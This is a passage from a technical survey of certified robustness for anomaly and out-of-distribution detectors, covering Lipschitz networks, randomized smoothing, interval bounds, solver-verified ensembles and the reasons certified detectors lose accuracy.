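| AnoGAN | 84.6% | 79.1% | 58.5% | 58.7% |

Wickes attributes the losses on MNIST to the usual trade-off between robustness and performance. He suggests that on CIFAR-10 the constraint may have helped the networks cope with more varied images, though the autoencoder's result may instead come from its decoder. The library's convolutional layers produced blurred reconstructions, so he gave the Lipschitz version a different decoder made of dense layers, which may have suited CIFAR-10 better. The Lipschitz networks also lacked batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs using batch statistics, so none of the detector comparisons isolates the effect of the constraint.

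The choice of constant probably explains much of the autoencoder's lower AUROC on MNIST. Wickes's selection rule subtracts a small penalty for steepness from the AUROC. The rule selects a constant of 50 when applied to his published figures, but he used 2. With 50, the AUROC for the digit 0 was 98.7%, about the same as the ordinary autoencoder's 98.5%.

Wickes computed no certified radii and ran no attacks. To compare robustness, he measured how much each network stretched the distance between randomly chosen pairs of test images. The largest stretch was about 2 to 10 times smaller in the Lipschitz autoencoders and Deep SVDD networks than in the ordinary ones. He concludes that the Lipschitz versions are much more robust, but this evidence is weak. Two different test images are usually far apart, so the stretch between them is a poor guide to the effect of the worst small perturbation. The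 comparison also leaves out how far the scores lie from the threshold.

The certified radii would be small. On MNIST, the largest stretch in the Lipschitz Deep SVDD networks was 0.66, but a certificate would have to divide the score's distance from the threshold by 50. For a score 0.4 from the threshold, the radius would be 0.008, or 0.07/255 per pixel if the change is spread evenly over the whole image. This radius would hold only if every layer stays within its Lipschitz limit. The thesis's tables list ordinary dense layers in the Lipschitz autoencoder and Deep SVDD, although its text describes constrained ones for the autoencoder's decoder.

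AnoGAN failed in a different way, through mode collapse. It trains a generator to turn random noise into images of the normal class, but at every constant the Lipschitz generator produced almost the same image whatever the noise. Wickes attributes this to the missing batch normalization. AnoGAN scores an input by taking 500 gradient steps in search of the noise whose image is most similar to it, then measuring the remaining difference. The AUROC stayed fairly high because the generator's one image still resembled the normal class. The search was so slow that the tests used only 1,000 images.

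Wickes adds that Lipschitz layers might not have made AnoGAN's score Lipschitz even without mode collapse, because they do not constrain the search. If the search always found the closest image, the pixel difference would be the distance from the input to the set of images the generator can produce. This distance is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ1 norm, which AnoGAN uses, for any generator. But a search that stops after 500 steps may miss the closest image, so the guarantee does not apply. A fully collapsed generator can produce only one image, so the search cannot affect the pixel difference, and that part of the score is 1-Lipschitz.

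## Guarantees for detectors without a 1-Lipschitz architecture

The certificates described so far require a network built and trained under a Lipschitz constraint. Other methods aim at guarantees for networks without that constraint. They differ in what they bound, how they measure a perturbation, how certain the result is, and how much computation they need per input.

| Method | What it bounds | Perturbations | Certainty | Work per input |
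|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz network | change in the score | usually Euclidean, any size | certain | one run of the network |
| Randomized smoothing | share of noisy copies that raise an alarm | Euclidean, any size | a chosen probability, such as 99.9% | hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Interval bounds | range of every number in the network | ℓ∞, one budget at a time | certain | a few runs |
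| Exact solver | highest possible score | often ℓ∞, one budget at a time | certain | a search that can grow exponentially with network size |
| Estimated Lipschitz constant | change in a classifier's margin | Euclidean, one budget at a time | none for untested inputs | about ten gradient steps or more |

### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Randomized smoothing turns any detector into a new one that runs the original on many noisy copies of the input. Let p(x) be the probability that the original detector raises an alarm on x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The smoothed detector raises an alarm if p(x) exceeds ½. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the method works for any model without modification because the certificate depends only on p(x).

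The original detector may have an enormous Lipschitz constant or none at all, but the smoothed one has a known constant on a suitable scale. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, turns the probability p(x) into a score that can take any value. This score is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm:

|Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

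Let A be the set of inputs on which the original detector raises an alarm, so that p(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x lands in A. An attacker who adds δ to x shifts the centre of the noise by δ. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, among all sets with the same initial probability, this shift raises the probability most for a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Only the noise along δ affects whether a noisy copy lands in the half-space, and that noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so a probability of Φ(a) before the shift becomes Φ(a + ‖δ‖/σ) after it. The probit of p therefore rises by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and swapping x and x + δ gives the same limit for a fall.

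The usual certificate then applies with Φ⁻¹(p(x)) as the score, Φ⁻¹(½) = 0 as the threshold and L = 1/σ:

r(x) = σ|Φ⁻¹(p(x))|.

If σ = 0.5 and the detector raises an alarm on 90% of the noisy copies, the probit is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. At 99%, the radius is 1.16. More noise would enlarge the radius if the share of alarms stayed the same, but strong noise hides the difference between normal and anomalous inputs.

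The required share can differ from one half. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) considers the one-sided task of keeping flagged inputs flagged as unsafe, and observes that a lower required share enlarges the certified radius. If 10% of the noisy copies were enough for an alarm, the threshold would move from 0 to −1.28, and the radius of the alarm above would double to 1.28. The radius of inputs that raise no alarm would shrink. For an input that triggers an alarm on 5% of its copies, it would fall from 0.82 to 0.18.

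Nobody can compute p(x) exactly for a neural network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the theorem concerns exact probabilities, so an experiment has to estimate them from samples and use a statistical confidence bound. The number of samples therefore limits the radius that can be certified, however robust the detector is. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies trigger an alarm, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p(x) is only 0.9931, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. Using 10,000 copies raises the limit only to 3.20σ.

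*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates from 200 samples with the results of attacks. Measured robustness was higher than certified robustness in every case, by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the cautious sampling bound. The comparison is rough because the measured figure leaves out inputs that the detector already misclassified. The attacks also targeted a different model, so a direct attack might have narrowed the gap.

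### Certificates under dynamic time warping

A Euclidean radius is a poor measure for time series. If a flat signal has a single spike of height 1, delaying the spike by one time step changes the signal by √2 in the Euclidean norm, although its shape is the same. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches each reading in one series to a nearby reading in the other, in order and with repeats allowed, and then measures the remaining difference. The two spikes match perfectly, so the DTW distance between the signals is 0.

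Liu, Alpcan and colleagues presented the first certificate for this distance in *Fortifying Time Series* at NeurIPS 2025. They smooth the anomaly score by taking its median over noisy copies of the input, which is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme scores. The median exceeds the threshold exactly when more than half of the copies would raise an alarm, so the argument above gives a Euclidean radius r.

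The next step converts r into a warping radius e. At each time step, a band around the series x runs from the lowest to the highest reading of x within w steps. DTW can match a reading in another series x′ only to readings of x inside that window, so each reading of x′ outside the band adds at least its distance from the band. The combined distance, called the Keogh lower bound, never exceeds the warping distance. If every series more than r from x in the Euclidean norm has a Keogh bound of at least e, then any series with a warping distance below e lies within r of x, where the Euclidean certificate already holds.

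The conversion gives a weak guarantee if the signal varies. Let Δᵢ be the farthest that reading i can move without leaving the band, and let R be the Euclidean norm of these distances. An attacker can move the series a Euclidean distance of R while the Keogh bound stays at zero, so the argument gives no warping radius unless r exceeds R. With the researchers' window of w = 4, the spike of height 1 affects nine readings, each with Δᵢ = 1, so R = 3. With their default noise level of σ = 0.5 and 1,000 samples, r can be at most 1.23, so the spike would have to be lower than 0.41 for any certificate.

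The published formula for e appears to overstate the radius. It is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest Δᵢ. The argument supports only e = r − R, which is smaller unless all the variation is in one reading. For the spike and r = 4, the formula gives 1.83. But moving each of the nine readings by 4/3 produces a Euclidean change of 4 and takes each reading only 1/3 outside the band, for a Keogh bound of 1, which is r − R. If the researchers' code uses the published formula, the radii they report are too large.

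Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, and the share of inputs with a radius above zero ranged from 11% to 99.9%. Three of the largest single radii are between 2.24 and 2.35, which conflicts with the sampling limit. With the stated settings, that limit caps the Euclidean radius at 1.23, and a warping radius cannot exceed the Euclidean radius it comes from.

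The highest certified share was for the detector COUTA on credit-card data, where 99.9% of decisions were certifiably stable after smoothing. But smoothing cut its AUROC from 90.0% to 30.0%, which is worse than chance.

The paper's main result is performance under attack, measured by the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of anomalies caught. The table gives COUTA's F1-scores, in per cent, under attacks of up to 1.0 in warping distance.

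| Dataset | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Euclidean-certified, attacked | DTW-certified, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 89.6 | 69.4 | 67.2 | 78.4 |
| SMD | 57.5 | 25.3 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 51.6 | 24.0 | 42.3 | 52.5 |
| UCR-1 | 68.2 | 8.4 | 76.1 | 94.8 |

The DTW-certified detector did best on all four datasets, but no certificate covers these results, because the attack budget of 1.0 is larger than every radius reported for COUTA on these datasets at the default noise level (at most 0.534). The choice of certificate does not affect the detector's decisions, so the lead over the Euclidean-certified detector must come from differences in the smoothing, such as the median or the step that removes noise from the copies. The guaranteed performance is lower, with a certified F1-score of about 50% on SMAP, a set of spacecraft measurements, at a warping budget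 of 0.2 with σ = 1.0.

The F1-scores are also "point-adjusted", so one flagged reading counts as detecting the whole anomalous stretch around it. *ARTA* criticises this practice for substantially inflating the results of time-series detectors.

### ARTA's stability bound

*ARTA*, which offers a stability bound but no certificate, trains its detector together with a second network that produces a mask M, with one number between 0 and 1 for each time step. A value of 1 keeps the readings at that step, and 0 replaces them with each sensor's average. The mask network is trained to raise the anomaly score while keeping as few steps as possible, and the detector is trained to keep the score low for both the full and the masked series.

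The stability theorem concerns masked series. If a perturbation changes each reading by at most ε, the score of the masked series changes by at most

Lε‖M‖₁,

where ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and L absorbs the number of sensors. With 100 time steps and a mask that keeps five of them, the bound is 20 times smaller than for the full series, simply because the mask has removed 95% of the perturbed readings.

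In use, the detector scores the full series without a mask, which is equivalent to using a mask of ones. ‖M‖₁ is then 100, so the advantage disappears and only the ordinary Lipschitz bound remains. The analysis derives no value for L, despite the spectral normalization, so an operator cannot compute a certified radius. The theorem only suggests why training with sparse masks might help.

### Interval bounds for out-of-distribution images

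Interval bound propagation suits the ℓ∞ norm, where each input value can vary independently within ±ε. It starts with those intervals and computes an interval for every value in each successive layer, up to the output. To get the upper end of a layer's output, each positive weight multiplies the upper end of its input and each negative weight multiplies the lower end. To get the lower end, positive weights multiply the lower ends and negative weights the upper ends. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

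Interval propagation always gives valid bounds, but they are often loose. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units copy it, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but interval propagation treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate across layers, so the method needs networks trained for it, and these have usually been shallow.

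Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which applies interval bounds to a classifier that also has to recognise images outside its classes. The normality score is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its most likely class, and an attacker tries to raise this confidence on an anomalous image. GOOD bounds how far any class's output can exceed any other's within the ℓ∞ ball. With ten classes, the confidence is always at least 10%, and if no output can exceed another by more than 1, it is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee and a classifier of CIFAR-10 images, the method guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% for every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

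Training lowers the usual classification loss on normal images and the confidence bound on other photographs, drawn from a set of 50 million. Even after filtering, this set contained some images of CIFAR-10's classes. Requiring guaranteed low confidence on those images would also lower the confidence on normal images, so a variant of GOOD applies the worst-case loss only to the photographs with the lowest bounds, such as the lowest 80%.

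The budgets were 0.3 per pixel value on MNIST, 0.03 on photographs of house numbers and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, GOOD's guarantee covers a change of 0.01 to all 3,072 values of an image, which has a Euclidean length of 0.55. OCSDF's does not, because its largest certified radius is 0.28, but it does cover a change of 0.02 to a single value, which exceeds GOOD's budget.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measure performance by a guaranteed AUROC, which compares the confidence on normal images with the highest confidence an attacker could produce on anomalous ones. This guaranteed AUROC corresponds to certified AUROC for an attacker who only hides anomalies.

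*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) describes GOOD's 91% classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 as far from the state of the art, although the same three researchers had reported almost no loss of accuracy in the 2020 paper. The 2021 paper adds that GOOD's network takes more memory than a ResNet-50 and that the method does not scale to tasks like ImageNet. Part of the difficulty is the number of output pairs, which is 100 for ten classes and a million for a thousand.

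Their successor, ProoD, separates the two tasks. An ordinary classifier of any architecture estimates the class, and a smaller network, the discriminator, estimates the probability d(x) that the image is normal at all. The combined probability of class y, out of K classes, is

d(x) × (the classifier's probability of y) + (1 − d(x))/K.

The classifier's probability cannot exceed 1, so the combined confidence is at most 1/K + d(x)(K − 1)/K. This limit holds even if an attacker controls the classifier completely, so only the discriminator needs interval bounds. With ten classes, if no change within the budget can raise d above 0.2, the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

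Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first, with interval bounds on anomalous images only, and keep it fixed while they train the classifier. They can then add a constant to the discriminator's output before the sigmoid that produces d. A larger constant makes the combined model more like an ordinary classifier and weakens the guarantee. For example, if the highest possible output is −2, d is at most 0.12 and the confidence is at most 21%. Adding 3 raises these limits to 0.73 and 76%. They describe the losses in accuracy and ordinary detection performance as close to zero.

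ReLU classifiers generally become more confident far from their training data, much as autoencoders can reproduce distant points. ProoD also handles this weakness, which no certificate around individual inputs can address. The last layer of its discriminator has only negative weights. Far from the data, the hidden values feeding this layer grow, so the discriminator's output falls and lowers the confidence.

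Both methods protect only anomalies, so an attacker can still cause false alarms by perturbing normal images. Researchers have also tried smoothing. According to Meinke and colleagues, an early version for Euclidean perturbations had a clearly lower AUROC than the best ordinary detectors, even without an attack. Liu and colleagues cite later work by Franco and colleagues (2023) that combines smoothing with a diffusion model that removes the noise.

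### Solvers and ensembles of small networks

An exact solver avoids the looseness of interval bounds by working out which ReLU units can be active together. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which rules it out for large networks. *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection* (Böing, Klüttermann and Müller, 2022) addresses this problem with a detector made of many networks small enough to verify.

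The detector, DEAN, trains each small submodel on a random subset of the input features. Training pushes the submodel's output towards 1 for normal data. As in Deep SVDD, the networks have no biases, so they cannot output 1 for every input. The anomaly score is the root mean square of the submodels' deviations from their average outputs on the training data.

For a normal input and an ℓ∞ budget, the solver checks whether a submodel's deviation can exceed a given value. Repeating the check with different values narrows down the largest possible deviation to any chosen accuracy. The root mean square of the submodels' largest deviations is an upper bound on the ensemble's score. If this bound is below the threshold, no perturbation within the budget can cause a false alarm. For example, if two submodels have largest deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, the bound is √((0.09 + 0.01)/2) ≈ 0.22.

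The bound for the ensemble is not exact, even if each submodel's bound is, because different submodels may need different perturbations to reach their worst cases. To measure the gap, Böing and colleagues constructed a single altered input for each of 20 MNIST images and computed its true score, which gives a lower bound. The two bounds differed by less than 2%.

If the upper bound is above the threshold, the operator can remove the submodels with the largest worst-case deviations until the bound falls below the threshold. In one MNIST example, 856 of 1,000 submodels remained and the AUROC hardly changed. It would not have dropped sharply until more than half were gone. Removing submodels cannot lower the bound below the smallest worst-case deviation of any submodel, so this method fails for large perturbation budgets.

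This repair applies to one input. It also lowered the bounds for other normal images, but each of those images needs its own check. The operator also has to keep the reduced ensemble fixed, because a system that chose new submodels for every input could evaluate an altered input with a different ensemble from the one the solver verified.

On eight tabular datasets with 10 to 561 features, DEAN's average AUROC was 88.9%, compared with 88.3% for Deep SVDD and 91.0% for RandNet, an ensemble of autoencoders. DEAN's verification time stayed constant because its submodels always have the same size, while the solver ran out of time on RandNet for the dataset with 561 features. Relative to the threshold, DEAN's worst-case bound was the lowest on every dataset, and RandNet's was sometimes more than 100 times higher. Part of that difference comes from looser bounds for the competitors. DEAN's guarantee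 covers the error that GOOD and ProoD do not address, but it does not cover hidden anomalies.

### Lipschitz margins on pre-trained classifiers

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a detector that works alongside an existing classifier and rejects suspicious inputs. It detects inputs that an attacker has altered to change their predicted class, not anomalies in general.

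Let q(x) be the margin, the gap between the classifier's two highest outputs. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the class from i to j. Output i leads output j by at least q(x) before the change and trails it by at least q(x + δ) afterwards. If the classifier is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, the difference between two of its outputs can change by at most √2L‖δ‖, so

q(x) + q(x + δ) ≤ √2L‖δ‖.

Any successful attack within the budget ε therefore produces an input with a margin of at most √2Lε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin that small catches all such attacks, but it also rejects clean inputs near a class boundary. An anomaly detector with a known L can similarly lower its threshold to τ − Lε to catch every altered anomaly that originally scored above τ.

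The theorem requires an upper bound on L that holds for all inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this version on CIFAR-10 images with SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz classifier. The detector caught every attack and refused 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. They report that a detector that refuses inputs with a certified radius below ε refused 22.0%, 59.0% and 86.0% at the same values of ε. But their formula gives a certified radius of q(x)/(√2L), so the two rules are the same. The lower rates must come from a difference in how they calculated the radii.

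For an ordinary pre-trained classifier, no useful upper bound on L exists. Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate L′, based on how much the margin changes between the input z and one point z′ within distance ε of it. Let m be the lead of z's predicted class at z′, which is negative if another class wins there. The simpler of their two detectors uses

L′ = (q(z) − m)/(√2ε)

and refuses z if q(z) + m ≤ √2L′ε. Substituting the first formula into the second cancels both q(z) and L′ and leaves m ≤ 0. The detector thus refuses an input if its search has found a nearby point that the classifier assigns to a different class, or a tie. This is a sensible test, because an altered input always has such a point nearby, namely the original image. But the search is not exhaustive, and if it finds nothing, the detector accepts the input.

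The researchers prove that the detector refuses an altered input x̂ if L′ is at least

L* = (q(x) + q(x̂))/(√2‖x̂ − x‖),

where x is the original image. A valid upper bound on L always meets this condition. An estimate from two points may not, because, like power iteration, it approaches the true constant from below. In use, the operator never sees x and cannot check the condition. In a test the researchers have both images, and their "certified" share is the fraction of successful attacks that the detector refused and for which L′ ≥ L*. For each of these, the theorem confirms a refusal that the test has already recorded. It guarantees nothing about any other perturbation, so the share is an empirical result about the attacks in the test.

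The share also depends heavily on the attack. The table shows the simpler detector's results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector rejected every attack in these tests.

| Budget ε | Clean images refused | "Certified" share, standard attacks | "Certified" share, attacks aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.3% | 63.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 76.4% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 74.8% | 83.4% | 16.5% |
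| 0.5 | 92.7% | 82.6% | 24.0% |

Taking the largest of several estimates of L′ raised the last column to between 96.5% and 99.5%, but also made the detector reject up to 5.8 percentage points more clean images. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, the simpler detector missed 12.6% of the successful attacks aimed at it, while the second detector, which also uses a nearby point with a high margin, missed 1.0%.

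The method takes much less computation than smoothing. The simpler detector needed 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 3.76 seconds for a detector based on smoothing. The main drawback is the number of clean images it rejects, which depends on how close they lie to a class boundary. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training, the share of clean images rejected at ε = 0.5 fell from 92.7% to 29.8%, and the detector still detected 98.4% of the attacks.

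## Why certified detectors lose detection accuracy

Certified detectors have often been less accurate than ordinary ones. OCSDF's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 57.4% before any attack, and DIFFINT lost 5.7 points when its designers constrained the decoder. Geometry limits the certificates of every detector, however well trained. Much of the remaining loss comes from how researchers currently build and train certified detectors.

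### A limit on certified radii

The Lipschitz formula implies that the certified radii of an accepted normal input and a detected anomaly cannot add up to more than the distance between them. The same limit applies to interval bounds, exact solvers and any other valid certificate. Suppose a detector accepts x and raises an alarm on z, with certified radii r_x and r_z. If r_x + r_z were greater than ‖x − z‖, some point p on the straight line between x and z would lie less than r_x from x and less than r_z from z. The first certificate would guarantee that the detector accepts p, and the second would guarantee an alarm on p. Both cannot be true, so

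r_x + r_z ≤ ‖x − z‖.

The proof works in any norm. Under randomized smoothing, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and if two radii break the limit, at least one of them is wrong.

Any detector that distinguishes a subtle defect from an intact part can give only small certificates for the two images. For example, a defect that darkens a square of 5 × 5 pixels in a greyscale photograph by 0.2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, has a Euclidean size of √(25 × 0.2²) = 1.0. If the detector accepts the intact part and flags the damaged one, the certified radii of the two images add up to at most 1.0, or 0.5 each if the boundary is halfway. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of size 0.5 spread evenly alters each pixel by only 0.57/255. The limit is even lower for fainter or smaller defects. For a spot of 2 × 2 pixels with a contrast of 0.05, the radii add up to at most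 0.1.

Under this limit, a detector can still catch every such defect and have a clean AUROC of 100%, but with small certificates. Accuracy falls if the designer requires a radius too large for the defect. An ideal OCSDF with its threshold at zero accepts everything within its margin m of the normal data, so with a margin above 1.0 it would miss the 5 × 5 defect even without an attack.

The limit also depends on the norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the same defect has size 0.2, or 51/255, which is large enough to allow a budget of 8/255 on each side. A stain of 50 × 50 pixels with a contrast of 0.05 is larger than that defect in the Euclidean norm, at 2.5, but its ℓ∞ size is only 12.75/255. This is less than twice 8/255, so no detector can certify both the clean part and the stained part at that budget.

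### Pixel distance and human judgement

The table compares the defect with three changes that rarely matter to an inspector, again for a greyscale photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Change | Euclidean size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 defect with contrast 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Random sensor noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 2.2 | about 0.04 |
| Whole image brighter by 8/255 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| Full-height edge with contrast 0.5, moved by one pixel | 7.5 | 0.5 |

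The defect is the only change that should trigger an alarm, but it has the smallest Euclidean size. A certificate that covers the brighter image must have a radius of at least 7.0 around the intact image, and a detector with that certificate must also accept the defect. A detector can still handle both correctly if its score changes little as the image brightens uniformly but sharply as the defect appears. A single certified radius cannot express this difference because it must hold in every direction.

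In a 1-Lipschitz detector, this defect can raise the score by at most 1.0. Normal photographs may lie much farther apart than that, so unless training makes the score insensitive to their differences, normal scores can vary enough to hide the defect.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) found that CIFAR-10 also contains useful information in directions where the images hardly differ. They used principal component analysis to rank 3,072 perpendicular directions from most to least variation among the images. Removing the first 512 left about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on what remained classified about 85% of test images correctly. With only the first 16 directions, which contain 72% of the variance, accuracy was about 43%.

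An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on the first 16 directions combined with the last 2,560, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 35% certified accuracy. The data vary enough along the first 16 directions for robust decisions, but those decisions generalize poorly. A small perturbation can erase the information in the last 2,560.

The geometric limit probably explains little of OCSDF's poor result on CIFAR-10. Certifying two images at a radius of 36/255 requires them to be at least 0.28 apart, and photographs of different objects usually differ by much more. Prach and Lampert also point out that people recognise such images accurately despite small perturbations, so an accurate and robust decision rule exists.

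### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

A Lipschitz constraint limits the slope of a network's score but leaves the shape of the decision boundary free. *Pay attention to your loss*, by Béthune and colleagues, therefore rejects the common explanation that the constraint reduces accuracy by making a network too inflexible. Dividing a classifier's outputs by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier with the same decisions. Béthune and colleagues also prove that a 1-Lipschitz GroupSort network can classify two classes without error if they are separated by some minimum distance. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which it could only memorise.

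Some researchers attribute much of the lost accuracy to the loss function. The cross-entropy loss for an example with label y, either 1 or −1, is log(1 + e^(−Ty f(x))), where T is the temperature, usually 1. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep scaling up its scores, so T determines how much weight the loss gives to correcting errors rather than widening the margins of examples already classified correctly.

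Suppose one example is correct with a score of 0.5 and another is wrong by the same amount. The table shows how much the loss falls when training improves either score by 0.5.

| Temperature T | Correct example, 0.5 to 1.0 | Wrong example, −0.5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 9.3 |

At T = 1, widening the margin on the correctly classified example reduces the loss more than half as much as correcting the error, so the network may misclassify difficult examples to widen the margin on easy ones. At T = 20, only correcting the error matters. Similarly, increasing the margin m in a hinge loss favours certificates over accuracy.

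A small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a well-chosen loss setting. Prach and Lampert used a single 1-Lipschitz architecture to reach either 93.2% accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, depending on the loss, but could not get both at once.

This argument only partly carries over to anomaly detection. A 1-Lipschitz score can represent the boundary of the normal data, because the signed distance to that boundary is 1-Lipschitz. But a one-class detector has to learn the boundary from normal examples alone, whereas a classifier has labelled examples from both sides. Raising T or lowering m can help the detector separate normal data from artificial negatives, but not necessarily from real anomalies.

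Detector designers also have no sound way to choose these settings. Classification researchers compare values of T or m on labelled validation data. For a detector, that data would have to include anomalies, as it did when OCSDF's designers tuned the margin for each class. A poor choice could also cause false alarms. In a toy example by Béthune and colleagues, a network trained at a low temperature ignored a small cluster containing 10% of a class. A detector might similarly flag a rare but normal product variant as an anomaly.

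### Data, capacity and loose bounds

Robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning. Prach and Lampert prove this with an artificial task in which each input has many numbers equal to 1 or −1, followed by one tiny number whose sign gives the class. An ordinary classifier can use that sign to make no errors, but an attacker can erase the sign with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to predict the class from the 1s and −1s, and an arbitrary table maps them to the class.

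With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 large numbers, which have 65,536 possible combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of the table, and the learner has to guess the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible tables, is therefore at most 50.8%, although a classifier that knew the whole table would be perfectly robust.

Real images are a less extreme case, but the amount of data still matters. When Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points to certified accuracy at 36/255. At that rate, raising certified accuracy from 61.7% to 90% would take about fifty times as much data, and probably more because the curve flattens near the top. Extra computation alone helped much less. In one-class CIFAR-10, a detector trains on 5,000 images, a tenth as many as the classifier,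 though detectors may not show the same gain per doubling.

Researchers disagree about how much network size limits certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues, who built LiResNet, suspected that certified networks were too small. They cited a proof by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting data smoothly can take d times as many parameters as fitting it at all, where d is the number of input values. But Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that classified almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly with a certified radius of 1. The network did much worse on test images, so fitting the training set is not the bottleneck with the present amount of data.

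*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) suggests that a larger network helps mainly when there is enough data. Without extra images, enlarging a CIFAR-10 classifier from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding images from a generative model raised the larger network's certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9%.

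Loose Lipschitz bounds reduce certified accuracy without changing the deployed detector's clean accuracy. The average slope of OCSDF's image networks rarely exceeds 0.3, while the certificate assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1. Proving a constant of 0.3 for the MNIST detectors would raise their mean certified AUROC at 72/255 from 57.5% to between 78.4% and 89.9%. The true constant may be higher, however, because the steepest slope can exceed the average.

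A tighter bound cannot make a fragile network certifiably robust. Brau and colleagues give the example of an ordinary residual network that classifies one CIFAR-10 image with a large margin of 10.2 but loses the whole margin within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate could exceed that distance. A 1-Lipschitz classifier certified the same image to a distance of 0.24.

### Attention and pre-trained features

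Many current image networks are transformers, which split an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Their attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from dot products between tokens, so changing a token also changes the weights used in its average.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm, because the slope of the output with respect to one token can grow with the variance of the others. For example, take three tokens of one number each, 0, c and −c, and let attention average the tokens themselves. The first token's dot product with every token is 0, so all three get equal weight and its output is 0. If the first token changes to a small number t, its dot products with the other two become tc and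 −tc. The weights shift towards c, and the output changes by about t(2c² + 1)/3. The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100.

Pixel values are bounded, so attention does have a finite constant on actual images. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues for this reason that restricting the inputs is no great limitation in practice. For a certificate, however, the constant also has to be small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) derives a bound of

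max(1, ‖v‖ max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the queries q and keys k are the vectors in the dot products, and the values v are the vectors that attention averages. The norms are root-mean-square sizes, maximized over the tokens. The bound is 1 if all three norms are at most 1, but 100 if they are all 10. Twelve such layers in a row would have a product bound of 10²⁴.

Most detectors built on pre-trained transformer features cannot get useful Lipschitz certificates. The distance to the nearest stored normal example is 1-Lipschitz in the features, so the detector's Lipschitz constant depends on the transformer, which was pre-trained without a Lipschitz constraint. Adding the constraint afterwards would change the features that make the transformer useful, so a certified detector would require repeating the pre-training with different layers.

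Lipschitz-constrained attention layers exist, but their results have been poor. One version replaces the dot products between tokens with squared distances, but Brau and colleagues note that its Lipschitz bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. The LiResNet team tried several Lipschitz forms of attention and found none competitive with LiResNet. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing can still certify a transformer-based detector, but it requires many runs per image.

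### The gap in 2026

LipNeXt avoids attention and learned convolution kernels. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in different directions, and reverses the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts replace convolution because, as the LipNeXt paper proves, a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1.

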